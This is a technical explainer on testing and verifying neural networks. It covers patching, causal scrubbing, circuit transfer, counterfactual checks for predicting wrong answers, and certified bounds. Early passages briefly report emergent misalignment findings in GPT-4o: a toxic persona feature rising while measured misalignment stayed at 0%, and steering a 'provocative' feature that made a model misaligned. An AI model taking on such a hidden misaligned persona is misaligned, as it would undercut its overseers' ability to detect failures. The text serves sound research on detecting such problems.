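| What to test | Example | Sign of a bad repair |
|---|---|---|
| The original failure | "Marseille is located in" | "Italy" has gone, but the new answer is also wrong |
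| Variants of it | The same question reworded or with multiple choices | Only the original wording works |
| Similar inputs that were right | "Turin is located in" | Turin moves to France |
| Unrelated abilities | General knowledge, arithmetic and code | Scores fall |

As with patching, the final test needs inputs that were not used to choose the steering strength, the layer or the number of training steps.

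Looking inside the repaired model also helps, because its answers may not reveal every remaining problem. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on data that was only 5% bad, the toxic persona feature became more active while the misalignment score was still 0%. If that feature stays unusually active after a repair, the developer has reason to test more inputs.

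## What the findings say about inputs that were not run

Editing activations is no substitute for testing more inputs, because each patching result applies only to one input, one donor and one edit. For example, a result might show that the network's answer to a prompt changes from "John" to "Mary" when one head's output is replaced with its output from the donor run. If a researcher patches each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn on the same pair of prompts, the results show how 144 altered versions of the network respond to a single prompt, but not what the unaltered network does with a different prompt.

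### Four claims and the evidence for each

The function from the earlier example should return the largest number in a list but starts its running maximum at 0. A programmer runs it on 3, 7 and pauses it just before it returns, when the running maximum is 7. Overwriting the 7 with 0 makes the function return 0, and overwriting it with −5 makes it return −5. Both answers are wrong, and the edits show that the running maximum determines the output.

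Of these two states, only a running maximum of 0 can occur in ordinary use. Any list of negative numbers leaves it at 0, but no list leaves it at −5, because it starts at 0 and never falls. The edits alone don't show whether a state can occur, so the programmer has to find a list that reaches it or reason about the code.

It helps to keep four claims apart, because each needs different evidence.

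| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A certain state would produce the behaviour | An intervention that creates the state |
| Some input reaches that state | One such input. Denying the claim takes an argument that covers every input |
| A mechanism explains the tested inputs | Edits on many of those inputs, including edits to everything the explanation leaves out |
| The mechanism also governs untested inputs | Fresh inputs of the kind in question, or a check on each new input when it arrives |

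Steering experiments support the first claim. When researchers at OpenAI added the "provocative" feature to a well-behaved model, the model became misaligned. This shows how the model behaves in that state, but not whether any prompt would produce that state.

Prompts can produce very few of the states that an experimenter can create by editing activations. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 different ten-token prompts. Its residual stream has 768 numbers at each position, and at 16 bits per number they can take about 10^3,699 combinations. All ten-token prompts together therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible vectors. A patch from a real run inserts a vector that some input produces, but combining it with the rest of another run may still create an off-distribution state.

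A single example is enough to prove that some input reaches a dangerous state, but the claim is hard to refute. A long search that finds no such input is some evidence that none exists, but a better search may still find one.

### How much a clean sample rules out

Random testing provides evidence about untested inputs without looking inside the network at all. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester draws n of them independently. The chance that none of the n fails is

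(1 − p)ⁿ

If the tester sees no failures, any value of p that makes this chance less than 5% becomes hard to believe. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that they have more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call the approximation very accurate for large n.

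With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in a thousand. Much rarer failures would almost certainly have escaped the same test:

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 tests find nothing | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 10 |

The tester would need about 3 million clean tests to bring the bound down to one in a million. Patching runs don't count toward that total, so patching 144 heads on each of 3,000 prompts takes 432,000 runs but leaves n at 3,000.

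Near-copies don't raise n by much either. Suppose the 3,000 prompts come from 15 sentence templates with different names filled in, and whether the model fails depends only on the template. The tester then has 15 independent observations, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 18% on the failure rate.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. Three thousand clean answers to English questions don't bound the failure rate on Italian ones. They also don't usefully bound how often an attacker would succeed, because an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures instead of drawing prompts at random.

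Rare failures may also have their own causes, as most of GPT-2 small's 884 mistakes on 100,000 indirect-object prompts did. A researcher who tried 100 random prompts would have a 41% chance of seeing no mistakes, and could then explain the successes accurately without learning that the model sometimes fails.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a demanding test of the third claim, that a mechanism explains the tested inputs. The researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. Software then replaces every activation that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and measures how well the network performs.

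Suppose a network reads three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is above 3. The proposed explanation is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, a later component combines the two results, and component C plays no part. On the input 5, 6, 7, the software could make these replacements in a single run:

- A's activation from a run on 8, 0, 4, because 8 is also above 3.
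- B's activation from a run on 1, 9, 2, because 9 is also above 3.
- C's activation from a run on any input at all.

The software also applies the same rule to whatever feeds into A and B, working back to the input. If A depends only on the first number, the second and third numbers that reach A can come from other inputs too. A detailed explanation therefore permits many replacements, which gives it many chances to fail.

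Redwood Research tried this with a three-part explanation of a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A score of 100% means that the network performs as well as it does without replacements, and 0% means that it performs as badly as it would if the right answers were shuffled. Testing the first part with each of the other two gave 88% and 84%, and testing all three together gave 72%. The full test mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in one run.

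The method also helped researchers find what an explanation had left out. They tested the simplest account of induction heads in a two-layer model, and it recovered only 35% of the performance. They then revised the account to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive information along a few more routes, and it recovered 86%.

A low score shows that something in the explanation is wrong or missing, but a high score doesn't prove that the explanation is right. In the example with three numbers, suppose that A really checks whether the first number is at least 5, and that no input in the data starts with a 4. "Above 3" and "at least 5" then sort the data the same way, so the false explanation permits the same replacements as the true one and gets the same perfect score. The two explanations differ only on inputs that start with a 4, and none of those were run. Redwood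 Research acknowledges that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

Two mistakes in an explanation can also cancel. Suppose GPT-2's name mover heads add 4 to the logit difference and the heads that oppose them subtract 1, leaving 3. An explanation that includes only three quarters of the name movers' contribution and leaves out the opposing heads also gives 3, so it recovers all of the performance despite being wrong about both groups.

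Some explanations can't be tested properly, because the software needs a second input that shares the relevant property. If only one text in the data has a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317, the software has no other text to swap with it. Redwood Research suggests giving explanations to an adversary, who tries to make them more specific in whatever way lowers the score most. This would expose some omissions, but the adversary would still be working with the same data.

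It is also unclear what score should count as passing. The method allows a replacement only when two inputs agree exactly on the relevant feature, yet researchers accept explanations that recover 86% of performance. The missing 14% may come from small losses on all inputs or large losses on a few, and the second case is much worse for debugging.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, wrote in a comment on the post that its main contribution was negative results, which led the group to abandon interpretability research a few months later. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Another commenter replied that the method had worked reasonably well on many toy models, and that explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up well when tested with it.

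*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns similar requirements into formal statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. The tests examine whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. The tests make the criteria for passing explicit, but their results also depend on the choice of inputs.

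### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Two possible rules for completing the sentence with John and Mary are to answer with the name that occurs least often and to answer with the name of whoever isn't giving the bag. In the standard prompts, the giver's name occurs twice and the other name once, so both rules give the same answer. They also agree when a researcher changes which name is repeated. But for "John and Mary went to the store. John paid and John drove home. Mary gave the bag to", the first rule gives "Mary" and the second gives "John".

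In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can fit one network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, they could interpret each circuit as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates.

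They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that might carry them out. To test each possible match, they changed a variable in the algorithm, made the corresponding edit in the network and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had far more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, even though they counted only the sparser circuits. The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to about 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

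These are toy networks, and nobody can run the same count on a language model. XOR is also a special case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise. All the explanations agree on the answers for those four inputs and disagree only about what happens inside the network. On a task with too many inputs to test, explanations may also disagree about the answers.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether having many explanations is a problem. On a practical view, an explanation is good enough if it lets researchers predict and control the network's behaviour, even if other explanations work equally well. If the aim is to understand the network, stricter criteria are necessary. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't a convincing criterion, because a single extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. For debugging, the practical view seems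 right as long as the researcher tests inputs on which the explanations make different predictions. Running the longer sentence about John and Mary takes one forward pass and rules out at least one of the two rules.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, identified a more basic problem with tests that learn where to make the edit. These tests train a function that translates a layer's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. The experimenter swaps one variable between two runs, translates the result back into activations and checks whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search allows only linear translations, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without that restriction.

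They proved that any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it will then have some translation that matches them perfectly, under a few conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for text. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

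Because the activations still identify the whole input, a sufficiently flexible translation can compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap and then write an activation that produces it. The patching test then succeeds even though the translation computed the answer instead of the network.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with random weights, which can't identify indirect objects, against an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then chooses one. With a flexible translation, the random models passed 100% of the patching tests. With linear translations, the test scores followed the models' real ability much more closely during training, although they were sometimes higher than the models' own scores on the task.

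The translations failed when the test prompts contained only names that had not appeared in training. An ordinary held-out set did not expose the problem, because the translations still worked on new prompts that used names from training. This is another reason to put new names, not just new sentences, in the held-out set.

### One task, several mechanisms

An explanation that is correct for one set of inputs may not hold for others that look like the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used four tasks: indirect object identification, addition, continuing a repeated sequence and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and stops just before naming the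 contents of one box.

They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, with changes such as three names instead of two, a sum written in words instead of symbols, or a question about a different box. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing the 5% of the model's connections that mattered most. They then paired variants that differed in one respect and tested each circuit on 200 new prompts from the other variant.

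A circuit found on one variant nearly always does a little worse on another. Rai and colleagues therefore compared it with the circuit found on the second variant, and counted the transfer as a failure if the gap in faithfulness was larger than they would expect from the random choice of test prompts, typically about 6 percentage points.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
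|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits carried over in fewer than a third of the pairs. The clearest drop was in Qwen, on lists of eight objects in boxes. The circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on other questions about the first box, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The model itself still answered between 96% and 99% of the questions correctly at the positions for which the researchers report its accuracy.

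The 0.93 was measured on fresh prompts, so it did not come simply from fitting the circuit to the examples used to find it. Testing more questions about the first box would have made that score more precise but given no indication of the 0.27.

The total of 136 is not a general estimate of how often explanations transfer, because about three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding and each variant appears in several pairs. A failed transfer doesn't always mean that the mechanisms differ. When only one direction works, the circuit for the harder variant may contain everything the easier one needs, plus something extra. The scores also depend on the ablation method and on keeping 5% of the connections. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, and all seven were in indirect object identification or entity binding.

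Mixing different inputs together can hide the problem. Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit in Llama using a set of prompts that was half addition and half entity binding:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit was largely two circuits side by side, one for addition and one for entity binding. Of its connections, 15% were shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. A researcher who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that the model adds numbers and finds objects in boxes by the same mechanism.

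This didn't happen in every mixture. When the researchers used a cruder estimate of which connections mattered, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. In another mixture, of entity binding and indirect objects, the separate circuits partly worked on each other's tasks, so there was little difference between them to hide. Still, high faithfulness doesn't guarantee that there is only one mechanism.

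Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. They estimated which connections mattered for each prompt, then grouped prompts with similar results. This separated different tasks cleanly. Within a task, four of the seven pairs that had failed in both directions showed a clear split, in which different circuits covered different variants, while random groups showed a split in only two. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. Sorting is therefore more useful for suggesting that a task has several mechanisms than for ruling it out.

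Fifty wrong answers may look alike and still have two or three causes. If patching a component corrects 60% of them, that component may be a partial cause of all fifty or the whole cause of thirty. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, but examining each failure separately often will.

### Checking the mechanism on each new input

If a mechanism may not carry over to new inputs, one remedy is to check whether it is working on each one. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* to predict whether a model's answers were correct. They call their most successful method counterfactual simulation.

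For indirect objects, the method relies on a known mechanism. The model determines whether the answer is the first or second name in the sentence, stores this position in a few directions of the residual stream, and outputs the name at that position. The method has a preparation step and four steps for each new prompt.

1. In preparation, the researcher uses distributed alignment search to find the directions that store the position, and collects prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
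2. The model reads the new prompt, and the researcher saves the activation along those directions.
3. The researcher inserts it into a run on one of the known prompts, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave the ball to". Normally the answer is "Tom", the second name.
4. If the answer to the new prompt is its first name, the inserted activation should make the model say "Anna". The researcher checks whether it does.
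5. The researcher repeats this with other known prompts. The more often the expected name appears, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

Using several known prompts matters because the rest of each prompt also affects the output. If the inserted activation produces the expected position in many different prompts, the model has probably computed a clear position, but if it does so in only a few, the new prompt may have left the position vague or wrong. The researcher can take the expected position from the model's own answer to the new prompt, so nobody has to supply the correct answer.

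Huang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks:

- Indirect object identification.
- PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts.
- RAVEL, which asks for facts.
- MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects.
- UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction.

The researchers developed each predictor on ordinary prompts, then changed prompt details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency sign or the wording.

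They compared it with two common alternatives. A confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. An ordinary probe learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using an activation, usually the one at the prompt's last token. They measured each method by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

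| Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy before and after | Best confidence score | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
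| MMLU, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. Most of this advantage came from changing the prompts. On unaltered prompts, the ordinary probe did better on PriceTag (0.955 vs. 0.907) and UnlearnHP (0.940 vs. 0.919), and confidence scores did slightly better on MMLU. The probe seems to have learned signs of a wrong answer that were reliable only for familiar prompts.

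Part of the improvement comes from the location of the activation. On indirect objects with names from another language, a probe trained on the activation that stores the position scored 0.806, while the same type of probe at the last token scored 0.607. Patching had identified a place where the information affects the answer, and a probe there was less likely to pick up something irrelevant.

But a component with a strong patching effect isn't always a good predictor. Huang and colleagues found that some representations in early layers had large effects but did little to predict whether the model would answer an altered prompt correctly. They suggest that the model computes these representations correctly whether or not it later makes a mistake. If an early layer always represents the names correctly, checking it can't reveal an error in a later layer.

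The method also requires that someone has already proposed a mechanism, located it, and collected a set of answers known to be correct. It does not need examples of wrong answers, which helps when failures are rare. Partial knowledge can be enough. For MMLU, the researchers used only the fact that every question was multiple choice, but the gain over confidence scores was much smaller than on the indirect-object task, whose mechanism is well understood. Each check also takes many forward passes, about 200 for one prediction with 20 known prompts and ten-token answers.

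The scores come from test sets in which half the answers were wrong, and most deployed systems fail less often than that. Suppose a check flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and 1% of all answers are wrong. Out of 10,000 answers, it will flag 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 990 of the 9,900 right ones, so about 8% of the flagged answers are wrong. That may be good enough for choosing which answers a person should review, but not for blocking answers automatically.

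Counterfactual simulation can detect when a model departs from a method that works, but it can also miss a defect in a method that works only on the inputs people have tried. The function with the wrong starting value runs the same steps on 3, 7 and on −3, −7, so a check that compares each new run with successful ones would find the usual mechanism at work on both lists and miss the failure. This happens because counterfactual simulation assumes that an input handled in the usual way will get the right answer.

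The check could also wrongly flag a correct answer because the familiar mechanism was inactive. The entity-binding results suggest that a model may use a different mechanism to answer a new kind of question correctly.

Counterfactual simulation also has to run a new input before it can predict anything about that input. It can flag an answer before a user relies on it, but it can't find a prompt that will cause a future failure or show that no such prompt exists. Ruling out such prompts would require a proof or certificate that covers a whole set of inputs.

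## Guarantees over whole sets of inputs

Interventions and random tests cover only the inputs that someone runs. A guarantee for every input in a set needs a bound, which is a value that the output provably can't cross anywhere in the set.

### Bounding one neuron

Interval bounds are the simplest kind. Instead of one value for each number in the network, the calculation keeps the lowest and highest values the number could have. Suppose x₁ can be anything from 1 to 2, x₂ can be anything from 0 to 0.5, and a network with one neuron computes

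h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

y = h − x₁

The network fails if y is 0 or less. The lowest possible value of 2x₁ − x₂ is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the highest is 4 − 0 = 4, so h lies between 1.5 and 4 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

The lower bound on y is the lowest h minus the highest x₁, or 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which doesn't rule out a failure. But y can't be −0.5, because h is 1.5 only when x₁ is 1, and the subtraction used an x₁ of 2. The bound is correct but loose because intervals don't capture the fact that h and x₁ rise together.

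| Method | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| Intervals over the whole set | −0.5 |
| Intervals, with the range of x₁ split in two | 0 |
| Intervals, with the range of x₁ split in four | 0.25 |
| Keeping h as the formula 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |

Splitting the range in four is enough to prove that the network never fails on this set. But splitting every input in four gives 4ⁿ pieces for n inputs, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels. Keeping the formula gives the exact answer here only because the neuron is active for every input in the set. If a neuron is active for only some inputs, a verifier (a program that calculates such bounds) has to approximate it or treat the two cases separately.

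### Static analysis and state edits

Programmers have a similar choice between editing a run and static analysis, which reasons about code without running it. The earlier argument that the running maximum in the faulty function can never be −5 is a simple static analysis that covers every input list.

However, static analysis can be imprecise. Suppose Sumner and Zhang's small program can only receive the inputs from its two original runs, y = 1 with z = 3 and y = 2 with z = 6. An interval analysis records only that y is between 1 and 2 and z is between 3 and 6. It must therefore allow for y = 2 with z = 3, the mixture that copying y alone produced, and wrongly includes 5 among the possible outputs.

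Editing a state shows exactly what follows from that state, but only in one run. A sound static analysis covers every run, so it can't miss a failure of the kind it checks for, but it can raise false alarms about states that never occur. Similarly, sound bounds on a neural network cover every input in a given set, but they can raise false alarms about activations that none of those inputs produce.

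### Circuits that provably match the network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to find circuits in image-processing networks. They start with a few images and draw a small ball around each one, containing every image whose pixel values all differ from the original's by at most ε. A circuit C is input-robust if, for every image z in any of the balls,

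| f_C(z) − f(z) | ≤ δ

Here f(z) is the full network's output, f_C(z) is the output with everything outside the circuit ablated to fixed values, and δ is a tolerance chosen in advance. In these experiments the fixed values were zero, and for classifiers the output was the logit of the correct class.

The method checks a circuit by joining it to a copy of the full network so that both read the same input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove, within 45 seconds per query, that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, leaving a component out only if the verifier can prove that the rest still meets this bound. A comparison search used the same procedure but checked the bound only on the original images.

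| Task | Components in the network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the balls | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

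A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed on at least one input very close to the images used to find them. Adding a few components fixed this.

These networks are tiny. The digit network has 10,479 weights, and its balls allow each pixel value to change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which is too much of the network to be a useful explanation.

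The guarantee also covers only agreement between the circuit and the network, so if the network misclassifies an image inside a ball, the circuit may too. For digits, the tolerance was 2.0 logits, which is enough to change the answer when two digits have similar scores.

Another guarantee covers the values inserted outside the circuit. A circuit is patching-robust if its output on the original images stays within δ of the full network's output when the ablated components take their values from any input in the balls. This is like resample ablation with every possible donor in the balls. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found by zero or mean ablation passed this test. Certified circuits were about the same size, but took 90 minutes each to produce on the small photographs.

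Hadad and colleagues also define four levels of minimality, which they illustrate with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. Component 1 copies x₂, components 2 and 3 both copy x₁, components 4 and 5 both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and component 6 is always 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six, which equals x₂ because the equal pairs cancel.

| Level | What it guarantees | Example in the toy network |
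|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel each other, so a search that removes one component at a time can end up keeping both. A binary search, as in delta debugging, needs far fewer checks but provides only the weakest level of guarantee.

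Hadad and colleagues prove that removing one component at a time gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a working circuit. Adding components never breaks a working circuit if the circuit is both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching set contains the input set, and mixing parts of any two reachable states always gives another reachable state. The last condition is hard to meet. For example, it fails when two neurons copy the same input, because no input makes one of them 0 and the other 1.

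### Circuits that survive changes to the discovery data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies whether a component belongs to a circuit when someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples in the dataset used to find that circuit. Despite its title, it does not certify the behaviour of a circuit or a network.

Anani and colleagues delete each example with probability p, run an existing circuit discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify that a component is in the circuit if the share of runs that include it is above a threshold τ, and that it is not in the circuit if the share that exclude it is above τ. Otherwise they leave the component out as undecided.

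A changed example can affect a vote only in the runs that did not delete it. If r examples change, a run deletes all of them with probability pʳ, so the changes can move the share of votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A certified answer therefore keeps its majority as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) > ½

For photographs, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, which allows one change among 50 images. For one task in GPT-2 small, p was 0.99 and τ was 0.90, which allows 50 changes with 100 prompts, but each run then used only about one prompt.

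The guarantee holds only with 99.9% confidence, because the votes come from a random sample of deletions. It is also slightly weaker than the paper's theorem, under which the certified decision stays the same. The proof shows only that the answer keeps its majority. A component can't switch from in to out, but the majority's share of the votes could fall below τ, which would make the component undecided.

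On ResNet-101, an image classifier, the method takes only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search. Anani and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to find circuits in that network, then measured the circuits' accuracy on other kinds of images.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred versions | 57% | 72% | 92% |
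| Unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certificate does not cover these results, which are measurements. The circuits beat the full network partly because each one belongs to a single class, such as crocodiles, and the test used only images of that class. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. The table also shows each method's best score over all circuit sizes, so the choice of size depended on the test images.

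The full network got 93% of the photographs in the last row wrong, while the certified circuits got 94% right. The components left out of the circuits must be largely responsible for the full network's errors, as with the indirect-object circuit that avoided most of GPT-2 small's mistakes.

### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy over every possible input to a small transformer. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run them all. Doing so proves each model's exact accuracy, which averages 99.92% across the models, but each extra number in the list would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

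The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this mechanism to write shorter proofs. Because attention takes a weighted average, they could show that if a model is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the other lists made from those numbers. Other proofs used more of the mechanism to avoid checking even these lists one by one.

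| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but proves much less.

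The bounds loosen because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues describe this as a pessimal ablation, which inserts the most damaging value rather than a mean or random activation. Proofs often save time by using the worst value for each part separately, even if no input produces those values together. The interval bound on y was loose for the same reason.

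The averaging trick recovers some of the precision lost by bounding terms separately. Suppose the model's margin over the wrong answer is f + g, and both terms depend on the same number. When that number is 0, f is 0 and g is 10 or 11. When it is 1, f is 10 and g is 0 or 1. The margin is always at least 10, but the minimums of f and g are both 0, so adding them gives a bound of only 0. The trick moves the average of g in each case, 10.5 or 0.5, into f. Then f is always 10.5 and the rest of g is at least −0.5, so the bound is 10.

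Small errors without a known pattern are harder to handle. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, and suggest aiming for guarantees about typical cases instead.

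Random testing would give a better estimate of these models' failure rate. A few thousand tests would put it well below 1% with high confidence, while the 95.3% proof guarantees only that it is at most 4.7%. But the proof has no sampling error, and it also tests the explanation. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were higher for models whose attention was closer to the simple rule.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a later study got a tighter bound, without a longer proof, from a more detailed explanation of networks that compute group operations. It also identifies the main obstacle to scaling, which is that people have to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. It proposes building the proof from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. The proof bounds the error layer by layer:

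error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference. If K is 2 and each of 12 layers adds 0.1, the bound grows to about 410. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative for single MLP layers but too loose to prove anything about the whole model.

### How far this is from language models in use

Interval bounds are especially loose for attention. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tightens them by tracking how values vary together and using the fact that attention shares add up to 1. Suppose the first of three shares lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. The intervals alone allow the first two to tie at 0.5. But the first and third add up to at least 0.7, so the second can't exceed 0.3.

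In 92.5% of cases, the method certified that the most-attended token stayed the same in the second layer of BERT-tiny, a small language model. Plain intervals certified this in 3.8% of cases. A search for counterexamples showed that no method could certify more than 95%.

They also tested two heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had identified as detecting repeated names. For one head, they proved on all 60 prompts that very small changes to the token vectors would not change which token it attended to most. For the other, they could prove this on only one prompt. Even with the original vectors, this second head attended mainly to the repeated name on only 36 of the prompts.

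These certificates cover very small sets of inputs. They allow each entry of the token vectors to change by 0.001 to 0.002, which is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The original prompt is the only actual text in each set, so the certificates don't cover changing even one word.

Beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues also rely on a sampled estimate of the approximation error. They multiply it by a safety factor, but this is still weaker than a proof. With this estimate, they certified GPT-2's next token against the full vocabulary on 20 of 50 prompts. In the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, certifying second-layer attention took about 45 minutes per sample.

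In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study sets of inputs near a given sentence, including rewordings of it. For each layer of GPT-2, they bounded how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the real activations across such a set. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer cut the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 across the set.

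Current verifiers couldn't carry a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate set for each layer. Linking the layers into one proof requires each set to contain everything the previous layer can produce, but the set at layer 6 was about five times too small. Even a better verifier could not prove that GPT-2's next token stays the same in the 21% of cases where replacing a single word with a synonym changed it.

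Other projects make narrower claims. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies separate blocks of a trained transformer on a given set of prompts. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) builds models whose circuits a solver can check, and does not aim to verify arbitrary language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that Gross's and Hadad's methods still work only on small models, because verification and proof are hard to scale to modern transformers.

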